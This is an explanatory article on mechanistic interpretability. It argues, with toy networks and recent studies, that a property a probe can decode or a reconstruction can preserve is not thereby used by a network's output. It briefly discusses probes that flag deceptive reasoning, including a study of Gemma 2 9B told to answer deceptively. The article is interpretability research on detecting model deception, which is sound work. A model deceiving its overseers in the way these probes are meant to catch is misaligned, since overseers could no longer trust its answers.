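# What probes and reconstructions show about whether a network uses its internal representations

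## Layers, activations and what it means for an output to depend on them

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers take as input. Training shapes the activations but doesn't label them, so researchers need tools to find out what they contain. A probe is a small model, often linear, trained to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from the activations at one layer. A reconstruction is an approximation of those activations built from a bottleneck, which is a restricted code such as a few dimensions, a few active features or a short text. A good probe shows that the property can be recovered from the layer, and a good reconstruction shows that the code preserved most of the variation in the activations. Neither result shows that the network's output depends on that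 information.

The question comes up constantly in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many properties present in language models. Those studies left open which of the properties the models used. This matters in practice because a probe may flag deceptive reasoning inside a model, but researchers still need targeted interventions to learn whether the flag is a false alarm, as Barez and colleagues point out.

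### Activations and the residual stream

We can split a network in two at any layer. The first part, an encoder f, turns the input x into a vector h = f(x), and the second part, a reader g, turns h into the output y = g(h). The vector h is the activation at that layer for that input.

A map is linear when each number it returns is a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. A linear probe is therefore a set of weights, one for each coordinate of h, which define a direction in the space of activations. Variance measures how much a number spreads across inputs, as the average squared distance from its mean. The variance of a whole activation is the sum of the variances of its coordinates. Loss is a score for the network's outputs, where lower is better. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text.

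Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then adds to it twice. Attention heads fetch information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. If hₖ is the stream after layer k, and Aₖ and Mₖ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP, then, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

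hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Aₖ + Mₖ,

and so hₖ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + … + (Aₖ + Mₖ). The stream at any layer is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Components can therefore write to separate parts of the stream, and what they write stays there unless a later layer removes it. An activation in the middle of a transformer can hold information for the next layer, information for a much later layer, and leftover information that no later layer reads.

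### Dependence and correlation

The output depends on a feature of h if setting that feature to another value, while keeping the rest of h fixed, changes y. This definition by intervention comes from the general theory of causation. A barometer's reading is correlated with storms because air pressure affects both, but turning the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change, meaning that anything else that changes does so only through what the experimenter altered. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x, to distinguish it from observing that X equals x. When X and Y share a cause and X has no effect on Y, observing X changes the probabilities for Y, but setting X does not.

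In a network, the output and every coordinate of h are functions of the same input, so they always share a cause. A feature can therefore correlate closely with the output across thousands of inputs even if g does not depend on it.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) states the condition formally. One variable depends directly on another if, for at least one setting of all the remaining variables, some change in the second variable changes the first. A feature that affects the output on only one input in a million meets this condition, so a useful claim of dependence also has to specify on which inputs the output changes and by how much. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and alter every variable in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

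"Leaving the rest as it was" needs some care. The rest means the other parts of the same layer. Everything after the layer has to run again, or the change could never reach the output. It also presupposes a choice of coordinates, since a feature rarely sits in one neuron. If the feature lies along a direction v of length 1, the usual intervention replaces h with

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v,

which sets the component along v to c and leaves every perpendicular component alone. If a second feature lies along a direction that is not perpendicular to v, the same operation changes that one too, and the experimenter has altered two things at once.

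### Present, sufficient, necessary, used

"The network represents the subject's number" can mean at least four things. Take a language model that has to choose between "is" and "are".

- The information is present: a probe can recover it from h. The length of the sentence may be decodable in this sense, whatever the later layers do with it.
- The information suffices for the output: someone who had it, and nothing else from h, could work out y. Knowing that the subject is plural settles the choice of "are".
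- The information is necessary for the output: without it the network can no longer produce y. Deleting the subject's number leaves the model guessing.
- The information is used: changing it inside the network, with the rest of the layer as before, changes y. Switching the number from singular to plural turns "is" into "are".

Presence is the weakest of these. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, measures it by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. By that measure, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the printing works. Only the information about the streets helps a traveller find the way, so the paper's account also requires a representation to have a causal role in behaviour. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li,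 Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe an equivalent case inside a network, where one part of a layer holds the information and later computation takes its input only from the other part. They think this could plausibly happen, because when a layer has many dimensions, some linear map will probably pick out some simple fact about the world that the network never uses.

Sufficiency does not establish use either. If a layer holds two copies of the subject's number and later layers use only one, the other copy still suffices to predict the output. A stricter version of the claim requires that the network's own later layers produce the output from the representation. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of an activation with the same part from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes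 two directions of copying. Copying activations from a normal run into a run on a corrupted input shows which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction shows which are necessary to maintain it.

Neither result implies the other, as their example of two logic gates shows. Suppose that C is on only when A and B are both on, and that both are on in the normal run and off in the corrupted one. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run leaves C off because B is still off, but corrupting A alone in the normal run switches C off. A and B are therefore each necessary but not sufficient. Now suppose that C is on when either A or B is on. Restoring A alone switches C on, and corrupting A alone has no effect because B keeps C on. A is unnecessary in the normal run, but the circuit still uses it, since C follows A whenever B is off. Real transformers contain such arrangements.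 Some attention heads contribute little until a researcher disables another head, and then perform much of that head's function.

In a trained network, one of these claims can hold while another fails. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth, the number of brackets open at a given point, correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, so depth was present. Removing the directions the probe had found did not reduce accuracy, so depth in that form was not necessary. But blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while blocking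 a random link cut it by 0.014. Interchange interventions at the closing bracket restored nothing when applied before the second layer's attention step and everything when applied after it, so after that step the activation at that position was sufficient.

Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues, inside the attention mechanism, indicated that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes, so it would be premature to call them unused. The networks are also tiny, with one attention head per layer, and the task requires finding a single matching token. Both may favour a clean separation.

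### Complete cuts

The formula y = g(h) assumes that the input affects the output only through h. A set of activations has this property if every path from input to output passes through it, and it is then called a complete cut. In a standard transformer, the residual stream at one layer, taken over all token positions, is a complete cut, as Li and colleagues note, provided the layer's outputs have already been added to it. At the last layer, the vector at the final position is enough to predict the next token.

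A single position at an earlier layer is not a complete cut, because attention heads in later layers can copy the same information from other positions. Li and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work on a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Editing the board state in the last position's activation at one layer shifted the model's next move in the intended direction, but editing it at several layers worked better. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to unedited information at earlier positions, which re-enters at later layers.

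The output of an attention head or an MLP is only one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so information can bypass it. Elhage and colleagues describe a direct path that carries the embedding along the stream to the output without passing through any layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that, because the contributions add up, any component can influence any later one, even one many layers away. If altering one head changes nothing, the information it carries may still reach the output by another route.

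Current models typically apply position information to the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to determine where to fetch from, rather than adding it to the stream, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). This is not a leak, because a token's position does not depend on which token it is and can therefore be treated as a fixed part of g.

In some newer designs, information can bypass a single layer's stream. Attention Residuals, a 2026 design from the Kimi Team, replaces the plain running sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that in the full form, each layer receives a weighted mixture of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs, with weights that depend on the input. A late layer can therefore draw on an early layer's output directly. Another version saves memory by grouping layers into blocks and keeping only each block's sum. Going by the description in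 *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), a complete cut in this version has to include the embedding, the sums of all finished blocks and the partial sum of the current one, at every position.

The two smallest Gemma 4 models pose the same difficulty. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists per-layer embeddings, which give each layer its own vector for the token, and a cache of keys and values that several layers share. Only some layers produce keys and values, and the others reuse them (*kv sharing*, Sebastian Raschka's website). A late layer may therefore reuse keys and values computed from the stream many layers earlier. If an experimenter replaces one layer's stream in such a model, information can still reach later layers through the per-layer embeddings and the shared cache.

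If a network's output varies at all, it must depend on the layer at a complete cut. When two inputs lead to different outputs, their activations at the cut must differ, because g would return the same output for identical activations. Exchanging the activations therefore exchanges the outputs. Since this dependence is guaranteed, the open question is which features of the layer the output depends on. A perfect copy of the layer preserves the output exactly, but an imperfect reconstruction may lose the features that g relies on.

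### A toy network

All of this can be checked by hand in a network with two hidden numbers. Its inputs a and b are independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder f maps (a, b) to the hidden layer h = (10a, b), and the reader g returns the second coordinate of h, so the output is y = b. Both maps are linear, and h is a complete cut.

A variant of this network keeps the inputs, the encoder and the hidden layer, but its output gives both hidden numbers a weight of zero and receives b directly from the input over a skip connection, a link that bypasses the hidden layer. Every input still gives h = (10a, b) and y = b, but h is no longer a complete cut.

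## What a successful probe shows

### Training and scoring a linear probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on inputs for which some property z is known and stores the activation h for each one. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. When z is a number, such as the depth of a bracket, the probe predicts w·h + c, and training finds the weights w and the constant c that give the smallest average squared error. When z is a category, such as a word's part of speech, the probe uses a separate set of weights to compute a score for each category, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the correct category.

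Researchers then score the probe on inputs that were not in its training set. For categories, the usual score is accuracy. For numbers it is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of z).

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative value means worse than that.

In the toy network, h = (10a, b) and y = b. A probe for a with weights (1/10, 0) has an R² of exactly 1, but the network doesn't use a to compute y, so changing a doesn't change y.

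### A layer cannot add information

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, limits what any probe can reveal. For any property z and any function f,

I(z; f(x)) ≤ I(z; x),

where I is mutual information. Anyone who has x can compute f(x), so x supports every prediction that f(x) supports. Since a layer is a function of the input, it cannot hold more about the tense of a sentence than the sentence does.

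Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that BERT, a transformer that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, adds no information to the text. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the sentence can in principle be worked out from its vectors, so the two hold equal information about every property. The assumption is mild, because there are only countably many sentences and the vectors lie in a continuous space.

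Two layers can hold the same information in different forms. Suppose p and q are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a probe is trained to predict their product pq. A layer holding (p, q) determines the product completely, but the best linear prediction is the mean, because the product is uncorrelated with both p and q. A later layer holding (p, q, pq) contains no more information, but a linear probe on it predicts the product perfectly.

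Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. They fix a set V of predictors that an observer may use. Let H_V(z | h) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves when it receives h, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true z. Let H_V(z) be the lowest average loss without h. The usable information that h provides about z is the difference:

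I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a suitable fixed size, it equals R² times the variance of z, so the R² of a linear probe measures linearly usable information. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, but a realistic reader can use the content only after it is decrypted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a layer can likewise have high mutual information with a property but low usable information for linear predictors.

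Whether z can be decoded therefore depends on how the representation encodes it and on V, the set of probes the researcher chooses. The network itself processes the representation only through g, whose weights are fixed. V may contain a linear map that extracts z from a direction to which g gives zero weight.

### The dispute over probe capacity

Around 2020, the main dispute in this literature was how powerful a probe should be. A large enough probe can learn almost any task from a layer that preserves its input, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the layer represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed testing for this with a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might be labelled a verb in every sentence.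 Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang applied this to part-of-speech tagging with the language model ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Since the MLP memorised arbitrary labels almost as well as it learned real ones, its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy (97.2%) but raised its selectivity to 16.6. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from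 the first layer.

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the choice between "the layer encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task". If the aim is to estimate mutual information, every probe gives a lower bound,

I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − (the probe's average loss),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z without the activation. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train, whatever its size. For a baseline, they changed the activation instead of the labels. Their control function strips away context and keeps only the word's identity, and the difference in information between the full and the stripped activation is the gain from context. For parts of speech, they estimated a positive gain for BERT in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT held at most 12% more information than the control. Zhu and Rudzicz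 (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, later showed that randomised controls on the labels and on the activations are equivalent for the purpose of choosing a probe.

But if we measure mutual information, the data-processing inequality makes the answer uninteresting, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves observed. They called for a formal definition of ease of extraction. In 2020, Voita and Titov offered minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count covers the probe as well as its errors, so a large probe that gains little accuracy scores badly. *Bird's Eye* (2021) describes the method as a restriction on probe size. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing accuracy against complexity explicitly, since a researcher can easily game either one alone.

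Control tasks also rely on a weak assumption, that the layer doesn't help a probe learn random labels. A layer that identifies each word clearly makes a random label for that word easy to look up, so control accuracy partly measures the layer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model reached 74.48% on a control task and was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

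The right control also depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning restore the correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. To test for this, one control shuffled the true labels among activations at the same position. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. In the layers the paper concentrates on, all 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of about 0.26 on activations from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 on those from LLaMA 3.1 8B.

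| Control | What the researcher changes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | The inputs used for scoring | The probe memorised its training examples |
| Control task (Hewitt and Liang) | The labels, now random for each word | The probe's capacity to memorise words accounts for the score |
| Control function (Pimentel and colleagues) | The activation, now without context | Word identity accounts for the score |
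| Untrained network | The network's weights, now random | Architecture and input account for the score |
| Input-only baseline | The probe's input, now the raw data | The property was already easy to read from the input |

### Where the step from decodable to used fails

The inference from "decodable" to "used" needs at least four premises:

1. The probe read z from the activation and did not simply memorise its training labels.
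2. It read z itself, and not another property that correlates with z in the data.
3. The later layers depend on the part of the activation that the probe read.
4. That dependence reaches the output in question, on the inputs in question.

Controls help to rule out memorisation, and a data set in which z varies independently of the variables it usually correlates with helps to rule out a stand-in for z. Neither tests whether the later layers use z. In the toy network, the inference from a successful probe to use fails because g gives the first coordinate no weight. A better probe cannot fix this, because a probe's score depends on the encoder f, the inputs and the labels, but not on g. If we replace g with a function that returns the first coordinate, the probe for a still has an R² of 1, although the output used to be independent of a and now depends only on it.

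Correlation can make a variable look like a cause of the output when the network doesn't use it. Suppose that a and b now correlate at 0.9. Then a predicts the output with an R² of 0.81, and a researcher who saw only the data might conclude that a causes it. Setting the first coordinate to a new value still doesn't change the output. Even if the next layer depends on this coordinate, the output might not, because a later layer can cancel the effect.

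A probe can detect information that a network did not need for its training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They built versions of the training data in which a chosen property never varied. In one, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to separate the classes. They trained some networks on this data and others on ordinary data cut to the same size, then probed both for tense on new sentences, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. For a recurrent network that averages over the words of a sentence, the probe reached 82.93% after ordinary training and 82.79% after training in which tense was useless. The results were similarly close for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

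Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial embeddings, accuracy on tense fell but remained similar for the ordinary and controlled versions (63.75% and 63.07%). Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe detected the c well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller layers kept less information about it.

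These experiments show that a network can encode a property it did not need during training. They don't directly show that its output doesn't depend on the property, because Ravichander and colleagues did not edit the activations and measure the result. Later experiments, described below, did both.

### A probe's weights do not locate the signal

A researcher might still hope to learn from the probe's weights where in a layer the network keeps some information. A two-channel example from brain imaging, which Haufe and colleagues published in 2014, shows why this fails. Let s be the signal and n be independent noise, and let the channels record

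x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n.

The best linear decoder is x₁ − x₂, which equals the signal s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, even though the second channel contains no signal. The decoder uses the second channel to cancel the noise in the first.

The least-squares weights for decoding s are w = Σ⁻¹k, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels and k lists the covariance of each channel with s. If x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, and s and n are uncorrelated with variance 1, then k = (1, 0), because the second channel carries no signal. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns this into (1, −1), so the second channel gets a nonzero weight. The weights depend on how the channels vary together as well as on where the signal is. A channel that carries the signal can also get zero weight. If x₁ = s and x₂ = s + n, the best decoder ignores the second channel.

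This matters when a researcher uses a probe's weights as a direction for intervention. In the first example, raising s by 1 moves the channels by (1, 0), while a step along the decoder's weights also moves x₂. If the later layers use only x₂, the step changes the output, even though the output depends on noise and not on s. In 2015, Weichwald and colleagues worked out rules for which causal conclusions can be drawn from such decoders in brain imaging.

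A probe's weights can also vary widely while its accuracy stays stable. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried several versions of a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. The versions differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights, and all classified at least 98% of their training examples correctly. But the two least similar lists of the 30 features with the largest weights had an overlap of only 0.07 (shared features divided by all distinct features across both lists), so the largest weights did not identify a fixed set of features that the probe relied on.

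### Experiments that compare decoding with intervention

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 both probed a network and intervened on it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could decode and what affected the network's output. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. A vision transformer splits the image into patches, keeps a vector for each, and adds a CLS token, an extra position whose vector feeds the final classification. Huang and Chang took pairs of images with different numbers of objects and copied the activation at one position from one run into the other.

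In the middle layers, linear probes recovered the total count only weakly from patches containing an object. But when Huang and Chang copied such a patch from a two-object image into a one-object image, the answer changed from 1 to 2. The object in that patch was present in both images, so the copied activation must have contained information about the rest of the scene. In the final layers, probes on the object patches exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying those patches had no effect. Probes on the CLS token reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

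The researchers checked 20 image pairs and found the same pattern. With three or four objects, though, a copied patch often moved the answer towards the source image's count without reaching it. The middle-layer patches therefore carry a partial signal about the count, which fits the weak probe results. The architecture partly explains the final-layer result, because only the CLS token feeds the classifier after the last layer. In the middle layers, attention can still overwrite a copied count with information from the image patches.

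Sharma and colleagues tested in a different way whether their bracket transformers used the information a probe could decode. When only a few directions decoded the distance between brackets, removing them had almost no effect on accuracy, while removing equally many random directions reduced it substantially. They then trained the same architecture on template sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject despite up to three nouns between them. A probe decoded the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy, and blocking the attention link from the subject to the verb reduced the model's accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The model therefore used the subject's number, which reached the verb through that link.

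A probe can also suggest an entire algorithm that the network may not follow. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find a digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at position D is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 500, B = 16 and D = 1, the calculation is 500/16 = 31.25, rounded down to 31, and the remainder after division by 16 is 15. The networks answered 99.83% of new number–base combinations correctly. The formula suggests that they might compute B^D, then the quotient, then the remainder.

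Linear probes seemed to confirm this. At the token for D, they recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with 0.96. They recovered the answer with 0.94 late in the network, at an output position. Predicting the same quantities linearly from N, B and D gave only 0.25, 0.50 and 0.33, so the layers had made these quantities much easier to read.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions receive from the D position. They replaced the keys and values at the D position with those from another problem that had a different answer. If the output positions used the quotient from there, changing N or B should have affected the output. When the other problem differed only in N or only in B, all three networks always gave the original answer. When it differed only in D, they gave the other problem's answer in 99.84% of cases. The quotient could be decoded from the D position, but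 the output positions received only D from it.

Darade and Thorat's claim is limited to that route. A search for a small set of sufficient attention links found that N, B and D mostly reach the output positions separately, and the network may still do structured arithmetic there. Darade and Thorat also probed the networks before training and could already decode the intermediate quantities substantially, in some cases nearly as well as after training, so an R² of 0.96 can be due in large part to the architecture and the way the numbers are fed into it.

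A probe may also recover an answer that a larger language model fails to give. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) tested eight models of up to 9 billion parameters on text descriptions of engineering sketches. The models had to choose the relation between two elements from eight options, such as parallel or tangent. Linear probes had macro-F1 scores between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers to the same questions scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Macro-F1 is an average over the options that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and chance here was 0.125. One model, Mistral 7B, answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such preferences narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

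Liang and colleagues used several baselines to find out where the decodable information came from. Probes for the relation scored between 0.475 and 0.546 on untrained copies of the networks, so training had contributed a good deal. Probes for whether a sketch's constraints leave it free to move, which is a property of the whole sketch, scored 0.676 to 0.690 on untrained copies and 0.718 to 0.739 on trained models, so most of that score did not depend on training.

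This study is less conclusive about whether the models use the representations. The researchers copied activations from clean runs into corrupted ones, but they scored the result with the probe instead of the model's answers. They did measure answers when they steered the models by adding a chosen vector to an activation during a run. At the highest strength, steering moved at most 7.0% of answers to the intended relation, about as many as random vectors did. They tested only one way of steering and one pair of relations. Fine-tuning on 400 examples raised the models' answer scores to between 0.637 and 0.699, but it may have changed both the representations and how later layers use them.

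Tiwari and colleagues asked which parts of a probe's direction affect the output. Their probe separated true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B with an AUROC of 0.98 while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a learned dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. The top 200 features in the two rankings shared 22 features.

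They then deleted sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False".

| Deleted from the activation | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

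The features most aligned with the probe changed its reading about three times as much as the features high on both lists, but switched half as many answers. Alignment doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active, and a feature that is rarely active contributes little even if it is well aligned. When the researchers combined alignment with activity, they could use the probe to identify the features that matter fairly well. These results come from a single model, layer and task.

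### How often decoding and use coincide

The same figures can also be used to defend probing. Deleting the probe's whole direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, so the network was using that direction. The 22 shared features are about nine times the 2.44 expected by chance. In the agreement task, the network depended on the decodable subject number, and in the arithmetic task, the answer was most decodable at the output, where the network produces it.

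There are two reasons to expect such overlap. Training changes a network's weights only in directions that reduce its loss, so the information that training makes easier to read has often been useful for something. Attention heads and MLPs also begin by applying linear maps to the residual stream, which makes a linearly decodable property easy for them to read. But neither reason covers information that was already present in the input, in earlier word embeddings or in an untrained network, and information that was useful for something may not be useful for the output under study.

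The experiments above can't be used to estimate how often decodable information goes unused, because most were designed to demonstrate a gap between decodability and use, and several used small networks. They do show that inferring use from decodability is unsafe without an intervention. Probes are still valuable for finding hypotheses, a lesson Darade and Thorat draw from their own case, where probes had identified the quantities worth testing. Failed probes also require careful interpretation. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, but the middle-layer patches in the counting network affected the output even though a linear probe could barely read them.

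### What a probe can show about training

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, worked out when a probe result supports the claim that a model learned to represent something because of its training data. They trained a language model on a million short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each example gave the robot's starting state, its final state and the program, but not the states in between. If a probe recovers those intermediate states, either the model represents them or the probe computes them from the program's commands.

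To separate the two, Jin and Rinard imagined a world M′ in which the commands have different meanings, so that "turn right", for instance, turns the robot left. Write acc(A, B) for a probe's accuracy when the model has learned from world A and the probe's labels come from world B. The effect of the model's training is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M),

but measuring it would require training a second model on M′. They proved that a cheaper comparison suffices if M′ is a valid baseline, which means that

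acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M).

The conditions ensure that the alternative world is no harder to probe than the real one, both when model and labels match and when they don't. By the second condition,

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′).

Computing the right-hand side requires only the original model and two probes. If it is positive, the model's training contributed to the score. In the robot world, swapping the meanings of movement commands gives a language that is as hard to learn as the original, so both conditions hold by symmetry.

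The corrected scores were positive and ranked the results differently from raw accuracy. MLP probes were about 48% and 51% accurate on intermediate states at steps where training programs could end, and 12 and 15 percentage points remained after subtracting the baseline. The probes were more accurate on states at other steps, at 52% and 58%, but only 4 and 7 points remained.

This method needs a plausible alternative world, which many properties lack. For example, Jin and Rinard ask what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. The choice of baseline also affects the test's power. When they swapped only left and right turns, the corrected scores were close to zero, because the robot's path was usually a mirror image of the original and the labels were too similar. A score near zero from one valid baseline is therefore not evidence against the model.

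Even a successful probe shows only that the encoder f carries a property from the training data into the activation. It does not show whether g depends on that property.

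## Why explained variance does not measure importance

### Explained variance and principal components

Researchers score a reconstruction ĥ of an activation h by its mean squared error, E‖h − ĥ‖², where ‖h − ĥ‖² adds up the squared differences across all coordinates and E is the average over inputs. Dividing by the total variance removes the overall scale of the layer and gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

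FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. This is R² applied to the whole activation instead of a single property. Researchers use this score for very different bottlenecks, including SAEs and written descriptions.

The simplest bottleneck keeps k dimensions and is linear on both sides. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the best one. It computes the covariance matrix of the activations and takes its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, which are perpendicular directions of length 1, in order of the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along them. These directions are the principal components. The reconstruction from the first k is

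ĥ = h̄ + (v₁·(h − h̄))v₁ + … + (vₖ·(h − h̄))vₖ,

and its FVE is λ₁ + … + λₖ divided by the sum of all the λs. No other linear reconstruction through k dimensions has a smaller mean squared error. But the calculation uses only the activations, not the reader g.

In the toy network, h = (10a, b) and y = b. The two coordinates of h have variances of 100 and 1, so the total variance is 101.

| Coordinate kept | Reconstruction | FVE | Resulting output |
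|---|---|---|---|
| First | (10a, 0) | 100/101, about 99% | 0 for every input |
| Second | (0, b) | 1/101, about 1% | b, exactly as before |

With k = 1, PCA keeps the first coordinate and loses the output entirely.

Some layers of real language models are almost as lopsided. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at only a few token positions. Let w be this component's share of the variance. If a reconstruction copies the component almost exactly, then

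1 − FVE ≈ (1 − w) × (unexplained fraction of the remaining variance).

In one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside the first component. SAEs trained on that layer missed 33.0% of this remainder and still explained 99.96% of the total variance.

The dominant component has a function, unlike the first coordinate of the toy network. Massive activations draw attention towards particular tokens, and earlier work cited by Delisle and Tan found that removing the weights that produce them can severely damage a model. So high variance doesn't mean a component is unimportant either. But once a reconstruction has captured this component, even large errors in the others hardly change the FVE.

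Explained variance also depends on which tokens a researcher includes. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the dominant component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7%.

### Changing the variance without changing the network

Suppose the next layer multiplies h by a matrix W. Choose any invertible matrix A, replace h with Ah, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The next layer then receives

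(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh,

which is what it received before, so the network computes the same function. Linear decodability doesn't change either. A probe w·h + c on the old layer makes the same predictions as a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw on the new one. This is exact only for unregularised probes, which training does not penalise for large weights. A penalised probe may do worse on a coordinate that A has shrunk, because it needs a larger weight there.

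The variances do change. If Σ is the old covariance matrix, the new one is AΣAᵀ, and if every direction had some variance, a suitable A can produce any variance shares we like. In the toy network, if A divides the first coordinate by 100, the layer becomes (a/10, b), with variances of 0.01 and 1, and b now accounts for 1/1.01, or about 99%, of the total. The reader still returns the second coordinate, b, so the network's function is the same as before, but PCA with k = 1 now preserves the output almost perfectly.

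Picozzi (2026) applied this argument to language models in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. Any invertible linear change to a hidden layer leaves every predicted probability unchanged if the later computation compensates for it. When Picozzi applied random changes of this kind, the similarity scores computed from the models' activations fell steadily, while those computed from their outputs stayed constant to machine precision.

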